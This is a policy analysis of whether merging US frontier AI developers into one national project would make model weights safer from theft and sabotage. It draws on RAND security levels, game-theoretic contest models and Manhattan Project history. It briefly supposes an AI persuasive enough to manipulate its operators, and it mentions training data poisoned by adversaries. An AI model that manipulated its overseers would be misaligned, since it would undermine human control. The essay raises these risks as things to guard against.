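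*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on his essay, points to the contrast between this programme and his professed faith in the private sector. A more serious difficulty comes from one of his own footnotes, where he writes that a chief executive could carry out a coup without the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a government project. A general who refuses an illegal order is a weaker safeguard if AI systems can carry out the order instead. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances would be.

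The Harrises take capture more seriously. They warn that a political appointee who happened to be in charge could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want several people to approve major decisions independently, and they want to ban anyone from using the AI alone once it is persuasive enough to manipulate its operators. They also identify a conflict central to the defence case, which is that a project must restrict knowledge and control to a small group to keep secrets, but such a group is easier to corrupt and harder for outsiders to check.

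Neither proposal offers much protection if the government itself captures the project. Aschenbrenner says the state must take charge whichever administration is in office. The Harrises want the project to answer to elected representatives, which helps little if the elected leader is the one misusing it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* calls for plans to deal with an internal power grab, but assigns a division of the project to write them.

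An international project could keep the strong defences without giving any one government full control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding country a part. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches to shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

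## Whether security gets cheaper when there is one project to protect

A merged project needs one secure network, while three separate companies need three. But merging doesn't reduce every security cost. Tamper-resistant AI chips have to be designed only once, however many projects there are, and the cost of vetting staff rises with each person hired. How much a merger saves therefore depends on which security measures are needed and how good they have to be.

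### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker a developer at that level could probably stop. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and worked out which protections are needed against each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary cloud security, login codes as well as passwords |
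| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside testers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
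| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights cut off from all outside networks, eight independent layers |

A thief could get the weights by hacking, by bribery, or by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a developer needs guards and people who understand chips as well as secure software. This is a good argument for scale, because even a small frontier project needs the full range of specialists.

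The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Any estimate of SL5's cost therefore depends on a disputed view of what SL5 requires. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

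### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into a specification that engineers can build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to it. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

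The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on how fast data could leave an enclave would protect the weights even if every other defence failed. For example, a one-megabit-per-second line would take about three months to move one terabyte. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Nobody could write and run code directly inside an enclave, because every program would first have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature.

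The chips would decrypt the weights only internally and hide them even from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully do this, and makers of commercial chips don't design them to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them long before buying the chips.

Staff would complete a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and their employer would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. At least two people with the highest private clearance would have to be present in a secure area at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the attacker they have in mind. They also have no reliable way to detect training data that an enemy has doctored, which remains an open research problem.

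The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants any developer to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Cost estimates are rough. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He also cited a RAND estimate that the research alone might take five years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, put the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars, but he doesn't say how much of that is for security and how much an ordinary data centre with the same chips would cost.

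Companies probably can't save much by upgrading their existing data centres. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) found limited benefit in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre. The Harrises also reported a preliminary finding against upgrades in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Comer and Young describe a purpose-built alternative that works more like a factory, with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site.

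Isolation also makes a model harder to sell. A company that sells a model over the internet can't keep every copy on a sealed network, and RAND thought that developers would need more research before they could serve customers at SL5. A state project with no customers would avoid this problem, whatever its size. That advantage over companies may shrink. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of frontier models' value to come from automating research inside the company, which a company could do on a sealed network.

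### What developers have reached

The leading companies are far from SL5. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. One account of the report says the reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), while another says below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

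According to Faisal, Anthropic judged in an August risk report that its security was inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The company treated sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together undiscovered software flaws, as outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer's security was good enough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the companies' internal models, also puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that they were between SL2 and SL3, so they may have risen by less than one level in almost three years. These are mostly outsiders' judgements on a coarse scale, and attackers have improved in the meantime.

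The companies' published plans were modest too. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic said that year that it had met its own ASL-3 security standard, which is not the same as RAND's SL3.

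A merger would not change this starting point. The merged project would inherit three sets of roughly SL3 defences, and would then have to raise security by two levels at one organisation instead of three.

### Which costs a merger would save

Security costs fall into three groups, and a merger reduces only one of them by much.

| When the cost arises | Examples | Saving if three projects merge |
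|---|---|---|
| Once, however many projects exist | Designing secure chips, learning to detect doctored data | None, if the projects share the results |
| Once per project | Network design, vetting office, team of test attackers | Up to two-thirds |
| For each extra person or building | Screening employees, shielding and guarding sites | None, unless the merged project is smaller |

Forethought separates the last two groups when it discusses attack surface. The number of security systems rises with the number of projects, while the number of people and buildings rises with the projects' combined size. A made-up example shows how these two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose every project has 10 points of attack surface regardless of size, plus 1 point for each unit of size.

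- Three projects of size 20 have 3 × (10 + 20) = 90 points.
- One project of size 60 has 10 + 60 = 70 points.
- One project that a crash programme has swollen to size 90 has 10 + 90 = 100 points.

The merger saves 20 points because it eliminates two projects. The whole saving is gone once the merged project grows to size 80, a third larger than the three companies combined.

But a larger project would also have more to spend. Suppose each project spends 10 units of money on security for every unit of size. The three companies spend 600 in total, or about 6.7 per point of surface. The merged project of size 60 spends about 8.6 per point, and the swollen one spends 9. The swollen project has the most ways in, but each is better guarded. This is worthwhile where money buys protection, as with a network gateway, but less so where the way in is a person, because a higher budget does little about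 an employee whom a foreign service is blackmailing.

SL5 probably makes the costs that grow with a project's size more important. If a merged project uses five data centres to run its best model, it needs five weight enclaves, each with its own shielding, guarded entrances and cleared staff. All five can use the same design, but three separate companies could also share one.

Merging projects helps security most by pooling specialists. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team was two part-timers in 2022 and had grown to a few dozen people by early 2024. Three teams of that size would each be badly outnumbered by 1,000 attackers. A single team could cover more subjects, and the country's few experts in, say, attacks on chips would not be split among employers.

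Suppliers are harder to merge. The F-35 fighter was a single programme of great strategic value, and Chinese hackers still stole many of its plans. According to Ladish, they broke into some of the less secure contractors and used that access to get into others. An AI project that depended on hundreds of outside firms could have the same weakness even if its own network were secure.

Merging companies may increase the exposure of algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such secrets. Suppose three companies each have 1,000 researchers and 10 unique secrets. If every researcher knows all of their employer's secrets, there are 30,000 pairings of a researcher with a secret they could leak. If the companies merge and share everything, 3,000 researchers know 30 secrets each, which makes 90,000 pairings. Keeping teams apart could bring the number back down, but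 the project would lose some of the research benefits that justified the merger.

### The chance of at least one theft

In the earlier example of three independent companies, each with a 10 per cent yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft was 27 per cent. To bring that down to 10 per cent, each company would have to cut its own risk to about 3.5 per cent. With two companies, each would have to reach 5.1 per cent, and with five, 2.1 per cent. Several projects can therefore match the safety of one only if each is considerably better protected than the single project would be. This assumes that attackers would try as hard against each company as they would against the merged project.

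The companies' risks are unlikely to be equal. Suppose two careful companies each have a 2 per cent risk of theft and a careless one has a 20 per cent risk. The chance of at least one theft is then about 23 per cent. Halving the risk at both careful companies lowers that chance only to 22 per cent, while halving the risk at the careless one lowers it to 14 per cent. A government that wants to protect the country's models should therefore spend its next dollar on the worst-guarded company, even though that company may deserve the help least.

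Shared suppliers and software change the result because the three companies' risks are then not independent. The table below keeps each company's risk at 10 per cent and varies the share that comes from a flaw that would expose all three.

| Source of each company's 10 per cent risk | Chance of at least one theft | Chance that all three lose their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 27% | 0.1% |
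| A 5 per cent chance of a common flaw, the rest separate | 19% | 5% |
| Entirely a common flaw | 10% | 10% |

Companies exposed to the same flaw behave like a single project, which makes a first theft less likely. If their models are nearly equal, a country that fears even one leak would prefer the bottom row to the top row. Losing all three matters much more if an attacker wants to sabotage the models or if each company has secrets the others lack.

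The table may overstate the benefit of shared software, however, because sharing may also raise each company's risk above 10 per cent. Attackers have economies of scale too. RAND explains that flaws in widely used software are hard to find but easy to reuse, so states invest heavily in finding them and use them in many operations. The main restraint is that each use might lead somebody to discover and fix the flaw. An intelligence service might not spend years studying one company's custom software, but might do so for a program that all three companies use.

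A merger would leave some risks unchanged. If a shared supplier adds a 5 per cent chance of exposing everyone, on top of each developer's separate 10 per cent risk, three companies have a 31 per cent chance of at least one theft and a merged project has a 14.5 per cent chance. The merger still helps, but the three companies are about twice as likely to suffer a theft as the merged project, compared with nearly three times as likely without the shared risk.

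### Monocultures

The best-known warning against shared software is *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper by Dan Geer and six other security experts. It argued that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture, like a field planted with one crop that a single pest can destroy. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, but its technical argument doesn't depend on the publisher. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware exploited a flaw in Windows and infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

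A single AI project need not be a monoculture, because it can still use varied equipment. Thiergart and colleagues want every link between secure sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in either would not expose the data. They also want varied suppliers for other critical parts, where the market allows it. One project could do all of this, while three competing companies might buy the same chips and server controllers and manage their logins through the same outside firm. In 2022, Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish describes as not far from a gang of teenagers, broke into Okta, which provides such logins to many companies.

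Variety also makes theft harder only when a thief has to get past every defense, as with two different locks on one door. Competing companies with nearly equal models are more like two doors with one lock each, which make theft easier because the thief needs to open only one. Geer's argument is therefore a good reason to want several projects if the fear is that an attacker will disable all of them, but a poor one if the fear is that a thief will copy any one of them.

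### Free riding

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied defences of this kind in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the least diligent builder determines how safe everyone is. He contrasted this "weakest-link" good with a "best-shot" good, such as a ring of missile batteries that all fire at one incoming missile, where only the most successful battery matters. Hirshleifer found that free riding is milder for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, because a resident who skimps on the wall gets flooded too. It is worse for best-shot goods, because everyone hopes somebody else will do the work.

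Protecting nearly equal models is a weakest-link problem, but a careless company suffers less than the careless islander. It keeps its model after a theft, and much of the harm falls on other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden flaws in a company's AI for use in a future war. The flaws would not reduce the company's peacetime profits.

The economist Hal Varian extended the analysis to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When the weakest effort decides the outcome, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is, and reliability falls as more participants join. In AI, that participant might be a company that is struggling to catch up and can't spare a third of its budget for security, but has a model good enough to be worth stealing.

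A merger would help because one management could order the most careless department to improve, and would suffer more of the harm if that department didn't. But a project with 6,000 employees could still lose a secret through the least discreet person who knows it.

Designing a secure chip is closer to a best-shot problem, because one good design could serve the whole industry. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. A single project would have no one to wait for, but a government could also pay for the research itself. Nevo proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation fund secure hardware with the AI and chip companies, and that other agencies share anti-tampering technology that the government has so far kept to itself.

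### Whether a government could secure several projects

A Forethought researcher estimates that the US government could probably protect two to five projects at SL4, and perhaps at SL5. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Tens of billions of dollars is a lot for one company to spend on security that its rivals can do without, but a government that considered AI vital to national security could afford it for more than one project. Experienced people are scarcer. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command to stage realistic attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, with tools that private testers don't have. Five projects would need twenty of these exercises a year, compared with four for a single project. The same agencies would also have to supply counterintelligence officers and speed up clearances for all five.

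Separate projects could share some of this. In Nevo's plan, the government would own the SL5 data centres and run them with private partners, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Several companies could rent space in the same data centres while keeping their models, staff and management separate. They would save much of what a merger would save on buildings and guards. Sharing would also move them towards the bottom row of the theft table, because an intruder who defeated the shared defences might reach every company's weights.

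Forethought also suggests that the government could set very high security standards and leave the companies to meet them. The companies stand to earn so much from AGI that they might pay whatever it took to stay in business. A mandatory standard addresses Varian's problem, since no company could choose to be the weakest link.

Standards bodies have begun the technical work, but much remains to be written. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection, and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, connects it to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security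 Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic spying outside classified sites, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

Security rules would be harder to enforce than to write. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance. Examiners can confirm that a company has installed two encryption devices more easily than they can confirm that a foreign service hasn't recruited one of its engineers. And if every company complied by buying the same approved products, the rules would create the monoculture that Geer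 warned about. Regulators could reduce that danger by testing whether each company can withstand a realistic attack and letting it choose its own equipment.

The estimate of two to five projects seems plausible for SL4 but is much more speculative for SL5, since nobody has yet secured even one frontier developer to that level. Timing may matter more than the exact number. If AI became dangerous enough to need SL5 in 2027, there might be enough suitable chips, buildings and cleared staff for one project at most, and a government would have good reason to put its best models in one place. By the early 2030s, the government might have a working data centre to copy, and a second or third would cost much less to design than the first.

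## Whether a bigger prize draws a stronger attack

Assuming a fixed 10 per cent chance of theft simplifies the analysis but ignores that a foreign intelligence service might try harder when it stands to gain more. A simple model of a contest between one attacker and one defender shows what critics and supporters of a merger each have to assume. The model uses made-up numbers for illustration and does not estimate real risks.

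### The contest

The defender spends d on security. The attacker sees how strong the defences are, spends a on a single attempt, and succeeds with probability a/(a + d). Equal spending gives an even chance, and an attacker who spends three times as much as the defender wins three times in four. If the prize is worth V to the attacker, the expected gain after costs is

V × a/(a + d) − a.

Extra spending is worthwhile as long as each further unit adds more than one unit to the expected prize. The slope of a/(a + d) as a rises is d/(a + d)², so the attacker should stop where

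V × d/(a + d)² = 1.

Multiplying out gives (a + d)² = Vd. Taking the square root and subtracting d gives the best level of spending:

a = √(Vd) − d.

At that level a + d equals √(Vd), so the chance of success is

a/(a + d) = 1 − d/√(Vd) = 1 − √(d/V).

The formulas apply only while d is smaller than V. If the defender spends V or more, any attack would cost the attacker more than it could expect to gain, so the attacker does best to stay away.

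So the chance of theft depends only on the ratio of defence to prize. Better defences can, however, provoke more effort from the attacker. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, studied a slightly more general version of this contest and found that attackers facing a valuable target first increase their effort as defences improve, then give up. In the simple version, effort peaks when d reaches a quarter of V. For a prize of 100, raising the defence from 6.25 to 25 increases the attacker's optimal spending from 18.75 to 25, but the chance of success falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Heavier attacks after a merger would therefore not prove that the merger had made theft more likely.

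### Four cases

Suppose a country has 25 units to spend on security and can divide its AI work in different ways.

| Arrangement | Prize per target (V) | Defence per target (d) | Attacker's spending per target | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Four projects, each with a different quarter of the prize | 25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 50% |
| Four projects with near-copies of the same prize | 100 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 75% |
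| One project whose prize has grown | 400 | 25 | 75 | 75% |

Splitting the prize into quarters doesn't change the expected loss, which is 50 with one project and 4 × 12.5 = 50 with four. But if someone attacks all four independently, the chance of losing at least one quarter is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent, while the chance of losing everything falls to 6 per cent. A country would therefore prefer four projects if it could survive a partial loss, but one project if it regarded any leak as a disaster. Algorithmic secrets are somewhat like these quarters because they differ from company to company.

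Model weights are more like near-copies of one another, at least while the leading companies are close in ability. A thief needs only one copy, so each is worth the full 100, but the defence is still split four ways. The 75 per cent chance is for a single attempt at one company. A thief who can attack all four at once does better still by spreading the money, because the first units spent on each target raise the chance of success the most. Spending about 4.6 on each, or 18.5 in total, gives an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one copy.

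The bottom row shows the merger critics fear, which raises the prize to 400 while the defence stays at 25. The thief's chance is then 75 per cent, the same as for a single attempt on a near-copy. This is because merging four equal companies quadruples the defence around the best target, but the prize also quadruples, which exactly cancels the gain. If the government then raised security spending to 100, the chance would fall back to 50 per cent.

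The answer therefore depends on whether consolidation raises V or d by the larger factor. Nobody has measured either, so Forethought had good reason to leave the question open. The merger has a larger safety margin against a thief who could have attacked all four companies, since the prize would have to grow about twentyfold before the merged project was as easy to rob as the four together. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from putting extreme values into the formula, but a thief with several chances to steal the same thing does have a large advantage.

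### What the theory of defending several targets adds

Researchers developed much of the relevant theory after the attacks of September 2001, for governments that had to decide which buildings, ports and bridges to protect. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a defender who doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. The attacker sees the defences and picks the target whose value multiplied by the chance of success is highest. Protecting one target therefore pushes the attacker towards another, and a target can be too secure if its defences send the attacker to one that matters more to the defender.

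A central defender takes this into account. Separate defenders don't, and each spends money partly to make the attacker choose another target. Bier calls the result a "security race", in which they spend too much in total. Hirshleifer and Varian analysed the opposite problem, free riding, in which defenders spend too little. Which happens depends on who suffers from an attack. In Bier's version the victim bears the whole loss, but a robbed AI company bears only part of it, so AI companies seem more likely to spend too little. Both theories favour central control of security spending, but a government could have that without merging AI projects.

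Bier also finds that a defender with a very large number of equally attractive targets should guard none of them, because each one costs the same to protect while its chance of being attacked shrinks towards zero. This supports having few frontier developers, though three or five is far below the number at which defence stops being worthwhile.

Some defences protect every target at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) gives border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations as examples, and works out how a defender should divide its money between them and individual sites. For AI, the obvious counterpart is counter-intelligence. If 18.75 units spent on catching foreign spies helped all four companies equally, each would have an effective defence of 25, as strong as the merged project's. The total cost would be 43.75, compared with 100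 for four separate defences of that strength. The merged project would still be cheaper to protect, but by much less.

*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) compares systems that fail when any one component fails, like a chain, with systems that fail only when every component does, like a set of backup generators. The attacker has the advantage against the chain, and the defender has it with the backups. When several AI companies are nearly equal, theft resembles the first case because a thief needs to copy only one company's model. Sabotage resembles the second because a saboteur has to disable them all.

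Game theorists disagree about whether an attacker facing a chain would spread the effort over every link, because their answers depend on how much luck is involved. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, show that the attacker should pick one weak point at random if the side that spends more always wins. They contrast this with a result by Clark and Konrad, who used the a/(a + d) formula and found that the attacker should hit every weak point. In a laboratory experiment that Kovenock and Roberson ran with Sheremeta, participants under the a/(a + d) rule didn't follow the theory closely. They attacked all the targets less than 30 per cent of the time and a single random one almost 45 per cent of the time. Intelligence services have more practice than experimental subjects, but these results are some reason to treat 89 per cent as an upper estimate.

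### Where the contest misleads

The formula a/(a + d) assumes that luck reduces every advantage. Hausken uses a more general version that raises each side's spending to a power m. The higher m is, the more it matters to be somewhat stronger. He suggests that m was low for trench warfare in the First World War and high for the tank battles of the Second. With m = 2, the thief's chance against the single project in the table rises from 50 to 72 per cent. But a defence of just over 50 would deter the thief completely with m = 2, whereas with m = 1 it would leave a 29 per cent chance of success. No one knows what m is for stealing model weights. If it is high, a merged project would be safe once it reached the necessary defence, but would get little benefit from its extra spending if it fell slightly short.

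Real attackers also have limited budgets. Suppose the thief can spend only 15. The chance of robbing the single project is then 15/40, or 37.5 per cent, whether its prize is 100 or 400, while the chance of robbing one of the near-copies is 71 per cent. These numbers illustrate the Harrises' claim that China may have little room to try harder. Intelligence services can move people from other work, though, so the limit may rise once AI becomes their first priority.

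A fixed cost per attack favours several projects, provided that their secrets are separate. Bier represents deterrence as an opportunity cost, which includes the risk of retaliation, lost foreign aid and the lost chance to attack somebody else. In the simple contest, the attacker's expected gain after spending is (√V − √d)², which is 25 for the single project and 6.25 for each separate quarter. If every attempt carried a further cost of 10, say from the risk of expulsions and sanctions, the single project would still be worth attacking but the quarters would not. Before that further cost, the expected gain would be 56.25 for a near-copy and 225 for the single project with a prize of 400, so only a very serious threat of retaliation would deter an attack on the latter.

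A foreign service can also try again. If it expects a second chance, it spends less on the first, but two attempts on the single project still raise the overall chance of theft from 50 to 71 per cent. Two attempts on different near-copies raise it from 75 to 91 per cent. If the single project noticed a failed attempt and doubled its defence before the next one, the overall chance would be 63 per cent instead of 71. A merged project would apply what it learned everywhere at once, whereas a company that caught an intruder might prefer not to tell its competitors.

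The attacker in the contest knows exactly how strong the defences are, and this can help the defender. Bier and Zhuang both find that a defender usually does better by announcing its defences, because this diverts or discourages attacks before they start. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) describes one exception, in which the defender knows which sites are weakest and the attacker does not. Extra guards at a weak site protect it, but they may also reveal that it is weak. A government that rushed help to one of three AI companies would have this problem. The problem would not arise in the same way with a single project, because the attacker would already know where to attack.

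*Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* finds that whether splitting up a system makes it safer depends on the attacker's and defender's budgets, the cost of separation, the intensity of the contest and how much of the system has to keep working. The literature does not support a general rule either way.

### Equal dates or equal capabilities

Forethought's critics wanted to compare projects at equal capability rather than on the same date. One argued that most of the dangers depend on what the AI can do, and that any acceleration of AI development should be counted as a separate drawback.

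In terms of the contest, this critic holds V constant and lets only d rise, so a merger always reduces the chance of theft. This is the better way to think about the damage a stolen model could do. It also avoids blaming a merger for dangers that several companies would create anyway a year or two later. A merger might not even bring those dangers sooner. Pooled chips would speed up the work, but bureaucracy would slow it down, and another commenter pointed out that a project without domestic rivals could stop to investigate a worrying result.

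The Forethought researcher replied that V would rise even at equal capability, because China would take the merger as a sign that AGI was important and that the US intended to dominate. The critic thought this plausible but objected to the word "incentive", because China would be responding to what the Americans believed rather than to what the model could do, or would be competing for the sake of competing. Forethought changed the word to "motivation".

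The concession was probably unnecessary. A foreign government can't observe V directly, so it has to estimate what a frontier model is worth. If a rival is willing to merge its best companies and spend enormous sums guarding them, that is evidence of a high value. Bier's main analysis assumes that attackers know their own valuations, but she notes that in other settings an attacker may learn what is valuable by watching what the defender protects. A rational intelligence service could therefore respond to the merger itself, even if it had no desire to compete for competition's sake.

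Timing also matters because beliefs about the prize can change overnight, while secure buildings and vetted staff take years. Suppose the announcement of a merger immediately raises the perceived prize from 100 to 400, but for the first year the project has only the defences of one of its former members, at 6.25. The chance of theft is then 87.5 per cent. It falls to 75 per cent when the defence reaches 25 and to 50 per cent when it reaches 100. A single attempt on one of the unmerged companies would have had a 75 per cent chance of success throughout. In this example, the merger raises the risk of theft at first and lowers it later, so its overall effect depends on how dangerous the model is while the defences are weak. A government could shorten that period by finishing the secure site before moving the best models into it, provided it could keep the site hidden until the move.

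### Sabotage instead of theft

A rival that can't steal a model can try to stop anyone from having it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that no great power will let another build superintelligence unopposed, because the leading state could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Either way, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes.

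Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. The first is spying on developers' messages and devices. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed insiders tamper with training data or weights so that the finished AI performs poorly. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victim might blame bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

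Hendrycks and colleagues direct this argument explicitly against a single dominant project. The plan they criticise is more drastic than anything the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission spelled out. It would fill an American desert compound with requisitioned chips and top researchers, with the stated aim of a monopoly on superintelligence. Satellites could easily find the compound, and a large share of its scientists would be Chinese nationals. They don't think defences could save it. Surface buildings can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, at a total cost of several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff would remain a threat afterwards.

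Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals will keep up with an American superintelligence project by stealing from it if their spies can get in, but may sabotage or attack it if they can't. Stopping spies could therefore make war more likely. Bier makes a similar point about terrorism, where protecting one kind of target may push attackers towards methods that are harder for them but kill more people. Katzke and Futerman add that very strict security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single strike.

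They see three ways out of the dilemma but find none convincing. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might conceal its progress, but the project's electricity use, suppliers and staff would reveal it. Or China might think its own chances of winning were too good to risk an attack, but that requires a very close race, which would leave no time for caution. This last possibility also conflicts with the case for a merger, whose advocates want to pool American chips to create a large lead.

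Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes, as they say supporters of the race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Rejecting either assumption offers a way out of the dilemma, but it also removes much of the reason for racing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments would act so readily. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to interfere, and that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, so it would be an extraordinary gamble for either to bomb the other's data centres to prevent an apparently harmless activity. History gives some support to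 these doubts. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States never carried out such an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Rendall and colleagues don't rule out sabotage, however. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he takes the subject seriously. The danger would probably be greatest when everyone could see that the project was close to success.

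Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the case for strong security. Barnett and Scher point out that it requires projects secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and compare the heavy fortification of data centres to missile defences, which the superpowers agreed to limit in 1972 because a state that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. They want states to reach an understanding not to fortify, and to use inspections so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. A project that reached SL5 would block the quiet methods of sabotage and leave a frightened rival with only the violent ones.

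Having several projects protects more against sabotage than against theft. In the simple contest, suppose eliminating all of a country's frontier AI is worth 100 to a saboteur. If there is one project with a defence of 25, the saboteur spends 25 and has an even chance of success. If there are four projects with defences of 6.25 each, the saboteur has to defeat all four, and no level of spending is worthwhile unless the prize exceeds about 237.

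Having several projects offers no protection if they all depend on the same suppliers. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a blockade would cut off three American companies as effectively as one. Having several projects also offers less protection if a rival only needs to slow the leading company until the rival's own developers catch up, since one successful attack might then be enough.

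## What earlier concentrated secrets show

Governments have previously entrusted their most valuable secrets to one heavily guarded organisation. Advocates of a national AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Soviet spies repeatedly stole secrets from it. More recent thefts from the US government's personnel office, the NSA and the CIA involved digital files, which are more like model weights than a bomb is. These cases give some evidence on whether concentrating secrets attracts thieves, whether it makes the loss larger, and whether spreading the secrets out would have been safer.

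### How the Manhattan Project guarded its secret

In late 1942 the atomic bomb existed only on paper. Within two years the project had 125,310 workers, according to the historian Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Turnover was so high that, by his estimate, about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945. At Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium, a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most.

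The Manhattan Project was a single project spread across many sites. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, explains that this made uniform security difficult, and that hiring thousands of people from every kind of background made it likely that some would be spies. The rules called for clearing all employees and strictly limiting what they learned to what their own work required. The Army eventually opened eleven branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena. When the War Department tried to decentralise counterintelligence in 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, moved the bomb project's counterintelligence unit into his own command.

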